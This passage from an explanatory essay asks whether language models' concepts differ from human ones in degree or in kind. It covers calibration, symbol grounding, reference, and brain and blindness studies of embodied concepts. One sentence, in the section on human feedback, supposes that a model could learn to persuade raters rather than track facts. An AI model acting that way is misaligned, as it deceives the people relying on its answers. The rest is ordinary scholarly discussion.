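A common objection to claims like these is that they mistake differences in quality for differences in kind. The objection is strongest for metacognition, because people and models both have to decide when uncertain evidence is good enough to act on. Suppose someone's answer is right with probability p, and a right answer gains b while a wrong one loses c. Answering is worthwhile only if pb > (1 − p)c, which means p > c/(b + c). If a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a right one gains, the person should answer only if they are more than 90% sure.

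A model can follow the same rule but might still estimate p badly. It would then be poorly calibrated, meaning its confidence wouldn't match how often it is right. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could often predict fairly well which of their own answers were correct. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models "lack metacognition entirely". People are also far from perfectly calibrated. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) argues that people systematically lose track of uncertainty and mistake inferences for facts.

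There is evidence of a real gap, though. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers. *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* goes further, arguing that people and machines represent uncertainty in incompatible ways because people base theirs on a causal understanding of the world. The experiment could support either a difference of degree or one of kind, since the models' confidence could come from poor calibration or from the absence of any internal check.

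The reply works better for some of the seven differences than for others. The rule above treats b and c as given, whereas what a person stands to lose from a mistake depends on having a reputation, a job or a body to protect. A developer can give a model values for b and c through training or instructions, and the model may then behave cautiously, but this doesn't make a mistake harmful *to the model*. Calibration is even less informative about grounding, since two weather forecasters can be equally well calibrated even if one has stood in the rain and the other has only read reports of it.

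### Human standards

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warned in 2024 that people who judge language models by human standards can make two mistakes. They can overlook something incidental that prevents a model from performing as well as it could. They can also deny that a model's way of solving a problem is real competence merely because people solve it differently.

A study of grammar illustrates the first mistake. Earlier research had suggested that people were better than models at sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2022 that the people had received instructions, examples and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had.

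Potemkin understanding may partly reflect the same problem. A model that receives text in fragments has no direct access to letters or sounds, so rhymes and syllables are unusually hard for it. If it defines a haiku correctly and then miscounts the syllables, it may have the concept but lack a reliable way to count. This wouldn't explain errors in game theory, which doesn't involve rhymes or syllables, so a defender of the models would need another explanation for those.

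The seven differences come closer to the second mistake, especially when Quattrociocchi and colleagues infer from the fact that a model computes probabilities that it doesn't reason. Nanda's network added by turning numbers into angles. People don't add that way, but denying that the network was really adding for that reason would be prejudice.

Millière and Rathkopf's warning does little to support the claim that human and model concepts differ only in degree. They assume that the mechanisms may be quite different, and say that this is no reason to deny models competence. Their warning also doesn't mean that every unfamiliar mechanism is adequate. A taxi company could fairly reject the Manhattan network trained on shortest routes because it handles detours so badly, which would be a serious fault in a human navigator too.

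## Why would a concept need to be tied to perception and action?

The argument for bodily grounding is about what connects a word such as "horse" to horses, so it doesn't depend on showing that language models make mistakes.

### A dictionary as the only teacher

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition consists of more Chinese characters, so looking up a word only gives the learner more words to look up. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, with difficulty, much as scholars decipher ancient scripts using the languages they know and their general knowledge of the world. But Harnad thought that nobody could learn Chinese as a *first* language this way. He added in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary.

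Harnad criticized the type of AI program that had been most successful until then, which stored knowledge as symbols and combined them by explicit rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. A person could interpret the symbols as being about horses, but the meaning came from the person, as it does when someone reads a book. Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the problem of giving symbols a meaning of their own.

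His solution was to build meaning up from the senses. A learner first forms images of horses, which are enough to judge whether two animals look alike. To recognise a horse, the learner must also find the features that reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys. Once the learner can apply "horse" to whatever has those features, and has learned "stripes" in the same way, they could recognise a zebra at first sight from being told only that it is a horse with stripes.

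Only the elementary words therefore need to be grounded in direct experience, and all the others get their grounding from these. This is a fairly modest requirement, but a text-only model doesn't meet it because none of its words are grounded in direct experience.

Language models are neural networks and don't fit Harnad's definition of a symbol system. Harnad thought a network could avoid the problem as long as it wasn't meant to be a symbol system, but he had in mind networks that learn from sensory input. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a similar problem arises for language models, because the lists of numbers they compute with come only from patterns in text.

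Harnad also claimed that the only viable route runs from the senses up to symbols. A system that learned words first and then needed little extra training to connect them to things would be evidence against this. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) report in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that Patel and Pavlick found something like this. After a few examples that linked words to the world, language models could fit the structure they had learned from text to the structure of the world. The order of learning seems more flexible than Harnad thought, although the models still needed those few examples.

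### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out that intent. They argue that a system that has only received expressions has nothing from which to learn that relation.

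In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the underwater cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict B's replies accurately. Then O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

While A only wants to chat about the day, O does well because its replies only need to fit the conversation. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. O doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it repeats something B used to say in similar situations, "Cool idea, great job!" A may find this reply meaningful, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O can't help because it doesn't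 know what A means.

When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models can easily give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This doesn't strictly refute the argument, which covers only systems trained to predict text, because current models also learn from feedback and often from images. But Bender and Koller held that no amount of text would be enough, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system without meaning could only memorise. Nanda's network, however, learned a general rule for addition from examples containing only symbols.

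In a second example, a system trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then has to run a program. Bender and Koller think it would fail because its training data never showed what the programs do. They admit that some of the code consists of tests that state what a program should output for a given input, so a learner that could recognise these tests would have partial grounding.

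This concession is important because a program's output can itself be text, so a text-only learner can receive both an expression and much of what it is about. The same is true in arithmetic and spelling. But text can only describe coconuts, so the octopus argument is much stronger for concepts like coconut than for concepts in programming, arithmetic or spelling.

Some programs learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller say that if these programs became as accurate as programs that had such examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest the result might show only that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If critics can reinterpret every success in this way, no performance could count against the argument, which then rests entirely on the definition of meaning.

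Their evidence from children is more concrete. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learning English picked up distinctions between Mandarin sounds from a person but not from television. These findings are stronger evidence for the importance of other people than of the senses, since television provides plenty of sights and sounds.

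### Thinking as partial re-enactment

Harnad's argument and the octopus are both about how words get their meaning, not why someone who already has a concept would still need perception or action to use it. In *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that thinking of something partly re-enacts perceiving and using it. When someone drives a car, attention selects parts of the experience, and the brain stores a record of its activity. Records from many cars gradually combine into what Barsalou called a simulator, which can later recreate some of that activity, such as how a car looks from the side or how the pedal feels. On his account, having the concept of a car means having such a simulator. On the rival view, the brain translates experience into a separate code that keeps no trace of the senses, much as the word "car" looks nothing like a car.

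Barsalou extended the theory to abstract concepts by proposing that people can also re-enact their awareness of their own thinking. The concept of truth, for example, could draw on the experience of imagining a situation, looking at the real one and finding that the two match.

The theory that all human concepts depend on re-enacting perception and action makes some risky predictions. Disrupting the brain systems that control grasping should make it harder to think about hammers, not just to picture them. People who have never had a certain kind of experience should have different concepts of the things it reveals. If they had the same concepts as everyone else, or if re-enactment began only after people had understood a word, that would seriously weaken the theory.

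Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, distinguishes two versions of concept empiricism. The strong version is the view that sensory experience or representation is part of every concept, while the weak version limits this to some concepts. Chalmers thinks the evidence about people supports the weak version, with mathematical concepts among those that probably have no sensory part.

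The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people build many abstract concepts from bodily ones by metaphor. For example, English speakers say that prices rise and fall, which Lakoff and Johnson trace to experiences such as seeing a pile get higher as someone adds to it. They think the metaphor shapes thought as well as speech, so that people understand quantity partly through height. If so, what people know about height should affect how they reason about quantities. The theory would lose support if people treated "rise" as just another word for "increase".

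Lakoff and Johnson's theory poses a problem for anyone who uses it against language models. If bodily experience shapes how people talk about prices, arguments and time, it must leave traces throughout the text that models learn from. A model could then learn much of the structure that these concepts get from bodily experience, without having the experience itself.

Both theories are also about people. Even if they are entirely correct, concluding that a system without a body can't have concepts requires a further premise, and Chalmers notes that Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts in a non-sensory code. The theories would support a difference in mechanism. If a person's concept of a car is a re-enactment and a model's is not, the two work differently even if both are about cars.

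### Postage stamps

Piantadosi and Hill reject the idea that words get their meaning mainly from the things they refer to. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, but people understand both. Even "postage stamp", which seems to mean a small piece of sticky paper, could apply to stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that exist only online. People can see that these would count as stamps, though nobody considered all these cases when learning the word. According to Piantadosi and Hill, the cases share a role, in which someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

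Conceptual role theory holds that meaning comes from the relations between a system's internal states. Most people can't say what force and mass ultimately are, but f = ma means something to them because they know how force, mass and acceleration are related. A model could learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movement, which gravity produces.

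The network trained on simulated orbits predicted positions very well without finding the law of gravity, which makes that comparison less encouraging. Text may likewise contain the right relations without a model recovering them. Piantadosi and Hill would accept this, because they insist that only examining a model's internal states can show what its words mean.

Their examples also don't fully apply to Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which is based on what speakers intend to communicate. Bender and Koller allow that this can concern something abstract or hypothetical, such as a bank account. A word without a physical referent can therefore still connect to something outside language.

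A more serious problem is that relations alone may not determine what a concept is about. In Putnam's Twin Earth example, another planet has a liquid that looks and behaves exactly like water but is chemically different. People there who know no chemistry would connect their word "water" with rain, rivers and thirst just as we do, yet they would be talking about a different liquid. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, conclude that the inferences people draw from a word are not enough to fix its reference. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) adds that even theories that identify meaning with inference need some interaction with the world, including a link from seeing a cat to "This is a cat" and another from words to action.

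Some researchers hope that a structural match between a model and the world could provide this link. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that any structure will match many things. In a rat's brain, cells that respond to neighbouring places have strong connections, so the pattern of connections resembles a map. On Williams's account, this pattern represents the rat's surroundings only if the rat uses the resemblance to find its way and succeeds because of it. A text-only model's tasks seem to be about text, so a match with the world might be a by-product of a match with something in language. Williams still thinks such models might use these matches to represent the world, and that experiments could test this.

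Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, one that, like colour, matters for some concepts and not for others. When chemists discovered that water is H₂O, people's concept of water became richer, but there was "no hard transition" from a meaningless concept to a meaningful one. They argue that adding senses to a language model would similarly enrich the concepts it already has.

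### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen look for the connection to the world in the history of the words instead of inside the model. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't said anything. But if a student called Luke reads the same sentence in a very short article and texts it to a friend, he has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved this. Everything Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead, but the name still refers to Peano when Luke uses it, because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

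A model trained on the same article seems to be in much the same position as Luke. Critics say that it receives only the forms of words, but Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these forms have histories, which can fix what a word refers to even if the speaker doesn't know them. People who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms in this way. Whether a model's words refer therefore depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses them. Mandelkern and Linzen find the usual reasons for excluding models unconvincing, though they don't claim to have proved that models belong. They also consider only whether the model's words refer to Peano, and leave aside whether the model itself does.

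In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) objects that this makes reference too easy. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would be causally connected to its training text in the same way as a much better model. That would be a serious fault in a theory of understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen offer only a theory of reference, on which Luke can refer to Peano without understanding much about him.

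Their reply is also limited because somebody has to refer to a thing before others can inherit the word for it. People can inherit words, and they can also name something new when they see it. A text-only model could introduce a name only by describing the thing in words it already had.

### What feedback adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière think much of the dispute comes from using "grounding" for five different things. Referential grounding connects a representation to what it is about, and sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and movement. The other three are relational grounding (links between words), communicative grounding (what speakers establish as shared between them) and epistemic grounding (links to a body of facts). Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding matters for whether a model's internal states are about the world. Harnad's solution uses sensorimotor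 grounding to achieve referential grounding, but there might be other ways.

Some theories hold that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. It has that function if carrying the information led to success in the past. Training on text alone seems to give a model's states only the function of predicting text. If most writers thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a model that predicted their text well would give Sydney as the capital too. But training on people's ratings of a model's answers strengthens whatever produced the answers they preferred. If they prefer true answers, it strengthens states that track which city is actually the capital.

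Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a text-only model can have states that are about the world, particularly if it has learned from human feedback. They also argue that adding images isn't enough by itself to ground a model's states in this way. They don't claim that a model with such states understands anything.

Raters who can't check a model's answers may reward the ones that sound right, and the model's states might then get the function of persuading people instead of tracking the facts.

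Søgaard raises another problem. Suppose a model is already so good that training it with feedback doesn't change any of its weights. The versions before and after this training would be identical, but only the later one and its copies would refer to anything. Søgaard finds this absurd, but it is no stranger than the case of the AI therapist, which seems to understand only the Alex it has met. Anyone who thinks history helps determine what a concept is about has to accept some cases like this.

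### A thinker without senses

Chalmers asks whether any possible being could think without ever having had senses. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he felt nothing. He claimed the man would still be sure of his own existence. Chalmers describes a more extreme case, a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It might prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, or wonder what causes its thoughts.

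Chalmers argues that a pure thinker is conceivable and that no current theory gives a good reason to think it impossible. Some concepts may require experience, a body or contact with the environment, but the evidence that all concepts do is weak. Chalmers allows that someone might discover an essential feature of thinking that requires the senses. He also thinks that a human born with no senses would very likely never learn to think.

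Even if pure thinkers are possible, many concepts would be beyond them. They could not fully grasp red, painful or loud, and perhaps not walking or dancing. They probably couldn't think about Barack Obama either, because nothing would connect them to him. Chalmers therefore adds a thinker that can also use language, which is the closest parallel to a language model. It could acquire "Obama" and "water" from other speakers, much as Luke acquired "Peano". It could also talk knowledgeably about red, but only like a colour scientist who had spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She would still learn something about red when she first saw it, or at least get a new concept of it.

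Such a thinker might give much the same answers despite what it lacked. Chalmers reports that the text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on tests such as law school exams as the version that also took images. Images may help mostly by adding information, much of which a text-only model could get from more text. If so, people and models could differ in their grounding of "red" even if tests of accuracy hardly showed it.

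Adding images may not remove this difference. Images and text both reach a model as sequences of numbers, and the model may process them in similar ways, so it's unclear why only images should give it a sensory concept of red. Chalmers leaves the question open but leans towards the view that a text-only model might already be sensing in some way if it could process a text version of an image file well enough.

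### Getting round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models bypass the symbol grounding problem without solving it. On their view, models have no direct access to the world and rely on text written by people who had already connected words to things, so any semantic competence the models seem to have derives from human experience.

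Floridi and colleagues compare two routes from a person's question, h, to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, an ideally well-informed person consults reliable sources and interprets them, which gives the set P_human(h). On the other route, the person asks a model and interprets its output, which gives P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning that the person could have got every claim in it from the sources. They count any claim outside the human set as a hallucination. If Alice asks what plants need for photosynthesis, the human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water, so a model that mentions only light and carbon dioxide gives a sound but incomplete answer.

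This could be a useful standard for a reference tool, but it measures agreement with human sources, not with the world. If a source contains a falsehood, a model that repeats it can still be sound. The comparison also can't show that models lack grounding, because that is one of its premises. In the diagram of the two routes, an arrow representing experience runs directly from people to the world, and the model has no such arrow.

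Alice's knowledge of photosynthesis is also mostly borrowed. She has probably never measured how much carbon dioxide a leaf absorbs, and relies on people who have. If using text that others have grounded counts as circumventing the grounding problem, people do it constantly. But Alice has seen leaves and sunlight and drunk water, so she has grounded some of Harnad's elementary words in her own experience. Circumvention is therefore a strong objection to a system with no grounding of its own, but a much weaker one to a system that has some and borrows the rest.

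### Where the parties part

Søgaard sorts the main views about language models by whether they credit models with understanding how expressions relate to each other, with referring to the world, or with both.

| View | Grasp of relations | Reference to the world | Defended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| Relations only | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Structural match | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure mirrors the world's | Søgaard, in earlier work |
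| Shared language | Yes | Yes, because its words come from a community of speakers | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| Feedback | Yes | Only if the model has learned from human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

Søgaard now combines the structural and shared-language views. For example, structure might determine what a model's colour concepts are about, while proper names get their reference from other speakers.

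The form-only and relations-only views may be closer than they look, since Bender and Koller accept that models learn something about how words are related and mostly refuse to call it meaning. The disagreement about reference is harder to resolve. Søgaard's evidence for the structural view includes the success of programs that matched words in two languages without a dictionary, by comparing how a model's internal activity arranges the words of each language. But this only connects one body of text to another. Matches with images or brain recordings are better evidence, though even for these Søgaard claims only what he calls weak reference, which is reference to another representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

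Of these replies, only Piantadosi and Hill's makes the whole difference one of degree. On their view, a model's concept of a horse has fewer connections than a rider's, and sight and touch would just add more. Mandelkern and Linzen's reply is narrower. If they are right, a person and a model can refer to Peano in the same way, so they don't differ in kind on that point. But sharing a referent doesn't settle how much else their concepts have in common, as Luke's case shows. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw the important boundary between models with the right training history and models without it, and people and models can be on the same side.

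Chalmers concedes that human and model concepts differ partly in kind. He thinks a text-only model might have the same concept of a prime number as a person, but couldn't fully have a person's concept of red. Floridi and colleagues think all concepts differ in kind, because in their view all of a model's apparent meaning is borrowed from people.

Most of these differences would be superficial in Adler's sense if more data or equipment could remove them. Harnad thought that a system with senses could solve the grounding problem, and even Bender and Koller allow that a system that learned from photographs or interaction as well as text might learn some meaning. Many current systems are no longer limited to text. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe agents that act, observe the effects of their actions and adapt to them, which at least resembles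 the contact with the world that the critics wanted. Chalmers's example of red is harder to resolve. If fully having that concept requires the experience of seeing red, a camera would help only if the system using it were conscious.

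## How much do human concepts depend on the senses and the body?

The case for bodily grounding holds only if human concepts depend on perception and action. Researchers have tested this by scanning people's brains while they read verbs, interfering with the motor system, and asking people born blind about colours and animals.

The assumption that human concepts depend on the senses and the body has stronger and weaker versions. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a 2024 glossary by specialists, distinguishes theories in which concepts consist only of sensory and motor features from theories in which they include such features, often alongside more abstract ones. People might also need perception and action to acquire a concept but not to use it. Brain scans and brain stimulation mostly test how people use concepts, while studies of blindness mostly test how people acquire them.

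### Reading "kick"

The motor cortex is a strip of brain tissue with separate areas for moving the face, arms and legs. *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex* (Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller, 2004) used this layout to test whether reading about an action involves the areas that control it. Fourteen people silently read words in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain. The words included 50 each for actions of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The three groups were similar in length, frequency and how easily people can picture them. In separate scans, the same people moved their tongue, fingers or feet.

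Arm words activated part of the area active during finger movements, and leg words activated part of the foot area. Face words activated an area next to the one for the tongue, without overlapping it. Hauk and colleagues think this is because words such as "bite" and "chew" involve the jaw or the whole head more than the tongue. The readers didn't know the purpose of the study and had been told to keep still, so they probably weren't preparing to move on purpose.

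The proposed explanation is a simple form of learning. People often hear "kick" when they or someone nearby is kicking, and brain cells that are active at the same time become more strongly connected. This would link the word to the action much as Harnad wanted. But later scans have not always produced such a neat map. *Action/Verb processing*, a review of research on action verbs, reports that some studies found overlap between the areas for hand and leg actions, which the theory did not predict.

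### Part of the meaning, or a by-product?

Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that motor activity during reading might be a by-product of understanding. Thinking of a lemon can make someone's mouth water, but they don't need to salivate to know what a lemon is. Activity could spread from the concept of kicking to the motor system in the same way. They also pointed to patients with apraxia, who lose the ability to use familiar tools after brain damage. Some can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name it and say what it is for. Mahon and Caramazza concluded that concepts have an abstract core, which sensory and motor information enriches.

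A 2012 experiment by Pia Aravena and colleagues suggests that the motor response doesn't depend on the word alone. People held a sensor between their fingers while they listened to sentences. Their grip tightened slightly when they heard that someone was lifting dumbbells, but not when they heard that someone *wasn't* lifting them. They presumably understood "lift" equally well both times. *Why Language Processing Recruits Modality Specific Brain Regions* (2020) defends a general view that fits this result, which is that such activity comes from imagining the situation and not from understanding the words.

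If the motor system contributes to understanding, interfering with it should affect understanding. Pulvermüller (2005), in *Brain mechanisms linking language and action*, reports that magnetic pulses to the motor system's leg area made people quicker to recognise words for leg actions than words for arm actions, while pulses to the arm area had the opposite effect. In *tDCS to premotor cortex changes action verb understanding* (2018), researchers passed a weak current through an area that helps to plan hand movements. The type of current affected how accurately people recognised verbs for one-handed actions, but not how accurately they recognised abstract verbs.

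So the motor system can influence how people process action words. But participants in these experiments only had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, which takes little understanding. And in a 2011 experiment by Roel Willems and colleagues, inhibiting the brain area that plans hand movements made people respond faster to hand verbs, which is hard to explain if they needed that area to understand the verbs.

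Timing is another way to distinguish the two views, because activity that starts only after someone has understood a word can't have produced the understanding. For *Effects of TMS on Different Stages of Motor and Non-Motor Verb Processing* (2009), researchers stimulated the motor cortex at different moments after a verb appeared and measured how strongly a hand muscle twitched. Hand verbs had no distinct effect on the twitch after 170 or 350 milliseconds, when people are thought to retrieve a word's meaning. They did after 500 milliseconds, but whether they strengthened or weakened it depended on the task. This fits the by-product view. But Hauk and colleagues cite electrical recordings in which words for different body parts produced different activity after only about 200 milliseconds.

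Evidence from patients is also mixed. In 2008, Véronique Boulenger and colleagues tested people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement. People normally recognise a word more easily if they have just been shown the same word too briefly to notice it. Without medication, the patients lost almost all of this benefit for action verbs but not for concrete nouns, and medication restored it. But Parkinson's disease affects more than movement, and verbs and nouns differ in grammar as well as meaning. The result also concerns how easily patients recognised the verbs, and does not show that they had stopped understanding them.

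### The pen and the keyboard

A well-known 2002 experiment by Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak seemed to show that people use the motor system to understand ordinary sentences. They asked 35 people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. "Art handed you the pen" describes a movement towards the listener, and people were quicker to say that it made sense when they answered by moving a hand towards themselves. The effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9% of the average response time. Glenberg and Kaschak reasoned that people simulate receiving the pen, which prepares them for a similar movement.

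Eighteen laboratories tried to reproduce this, with Glenberg and Kaschak among the researchers. In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021), participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence. If it made sense, they let go and pressed another key, nearer to the body or further away, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. After exclusions, 1,278 participants remained, 903 of them tested in laboratories with native English speakers. The table shows the native speakers' average time to let go of the first key.

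| Sentence | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the listener | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Movement away from the listener | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

If the effect were real, people should have been faster in the top left and bottom right cells. Instead, responses towards the body were one millisecond faster for both types of sentence, so matching directions made no difference. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter.

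*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a 2023 consensus paper, calls the procedure complex and objects that the average hides an apparent split among participants. In almost every laboratory, they seemed to form two clusters, with matching directions speeding up one group and slowing down the other. But the clusters might result from how sentences were paired with responses. Each person heard a given sentence with only one of the possible responses, and some sentences lasted twice as long as others. Differences between sentences could therefore have pushed people's results in opposite directions, depending on which pairings they received.

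Morey and colleagues warn against treating the failure as a refutation of embodied theories, because it concerns one version of one task and doesn't affect the evidence from brain scans. That seems fair, but the experiment was among the most cited behavioural evidence for these theories, and the evidence from brain scans is still open to Mahon and Caramazza's objection.

### Animals that people have never seen

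The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He imagined a blind person who has learned that marigolds are yellow but thinks that "yellow" describes how they feel. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with 20 sighted people of similar age and education to find out what people learn about appearance without sight. Participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They also ordered animals by size and height.

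Kim's team considered two ways blind people might learn what animals look like. They might remember what sighted people tell them, for example that elephants are grey. Or they might infer an animal's appearance from its kind, for example that robins have wings and feathers because they are birds. If blind people mostly remember descriptions, they should agree most with sighted people about whatever is easiest to describe.

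To measure this, the researchers asked sighted people to label their piles and calculated a score that is higher when people use few words and agree on them. The table compares the scores with how closely the two groups' piles matched.

| Property | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

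Blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour, although it was the easiest feature to describe. The blind participants' mistakes also suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 30% said the same of elephants, while nearly all sighted participants said that both have bare skin. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes gave more accurate answers than sight. Sharks have scales too fine to see easily, and 55% of blind participants said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of sighted participants.

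People may seldom mention a colour even if it is easy to name, which weakens the argument against learning from descriptions. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed large collections of text, including film subtitles, and argued that sighted people's language is little help for learning the typical colours of animals. If they are right, blind participants did badly on colour because they had rarely heard the relevant facts. The participants could still have inferred the shapes and textures, but their doing worse on colour would be weaker evidence that they did.

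The averages also don't show some differences between the groups. Blind and sighted participants both knew that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants consistently judged bears to be bigger than cows. The blind participants were all attending a national convention and had about 15 years of education on average, so other blind people may know less about animals, or know different things.

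### Colour without sight

People born blind know more about colour in general than about the colours of particular animals. For his thesis *How the Blind “See” Colour*, Armin Saysani asked blind people to judge how similar colours are. A statistical method used their answers to place the colours on a map, with similar ones close together. For people born blind, the map roughly matched Newton's colour circle, in which red lies next to orange and opposite green. Earlier studies disagreed about whether blind people know this order. They may learn it partly from metaphors, since English speakers call red and orange warm and blue cool.

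Blind people also pick up associations between colours and other properties. People tend to think of red as heavier than yellow, and *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age do too, though less strongly. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked blind and sighted people to match musical tones to colour names. The two groups gave similar answers except for red and green, which the blind participants did not distinguish.

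In 2021, Judy Kim and colleagues compared how 20 blind and 19 sighted people understand colour (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). Trott writes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that blind participants agreed less about the usual colour of an object, but did as well as sighted participants at judging whether two examples of it would be the same colour. Both groups thought that two strawberries would probably match but that two pairs of trousers might not. They gave similar reasons, saying that plants and animals get their colours from nature, while people choose the colours of most things they make. Some blind participants thought that polar bears are black so that they can absorb heat in the cold. This is a sensible explanation, although only the bears' skin is black, not their fur.

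*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of reasoning by asking 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects have. Both groups said that a book of fairy tales has more colours than an instruction manual. A sighted participant explained that "the ones we own are colorful", while a blind participant said that colours catch children's attention. The blind group's answers correlated at 0.82 with other people's ratings of how useful it would be for each object to have many colours. Blind people therefore seem to learn some facts about colour from what people say, such as that school buses are yellow, and to work out other facts from what an object is for.

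But they don't seem to use colour in the same way. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* summarises a study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. They knew that bananas are yellow, but this seems to have been a smaller part of their concept of a banana.

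### Two forms of colour knowledge

In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Wang and colleagues looked for the basis of this difference in the brain. Some regions supported knowledge of objects' colours only in sighted people, while another, in the left anterior temporal lobe, supported it in both sighted and blind people. In *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (2023), Lu, Wang and Bi place the knowledge found only in sighted people in the posterior fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, and say that it relies on having seen colours.

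A sighted person therefore seems to store the fact that roses are red in at least two ways, and someone who has never seen a rose can still use one of them. In Adler's terms, this looks like a difference in kind, since sighted people have a form of colour knowledge that blind people lack. But it would be odd to say that a blind gardener has no concept of a rose.

The two forms may also depend on each other. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025) reports a study of 33 stroke patients and 35 healthy people. Patients with stronger connections between language areas and the visual area that handles colour had clearer representations of objects' colours in that visual area, and did better on questions about those colours. This is a correlation, but it suggests that even colour knowledge acquired through the eyes may need support from language.

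Researchers disagree about what this means for theories of concepts. *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain*, a review of these studies, calls the evidence for non-sensory knowledge derived from language "compelling". But in *Grounded Cognition*, Barsalou (2026) still maintains that much of conceptual representation consists of simulations drawn from several senses, and reports that some researchers see little or no compelling evidence for symbols independent of the senses.

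A defender of Barsalou's theory could reply that blind people re-enact the experience of hearing or reading about colours. But if re-enacting words were enough for a concept of red, the theory would no longer explain why anyone needs sight to have one, and a text-only model would be missing less than critics think.

### Why blind people aren't like text-only models

Even if people can understand colour without seeing it, it doesn't follow that a model can understand everything without sensing anything. People may be able to do without any one sense because the others make up for it, but a model that has no senses has no others to rely on.

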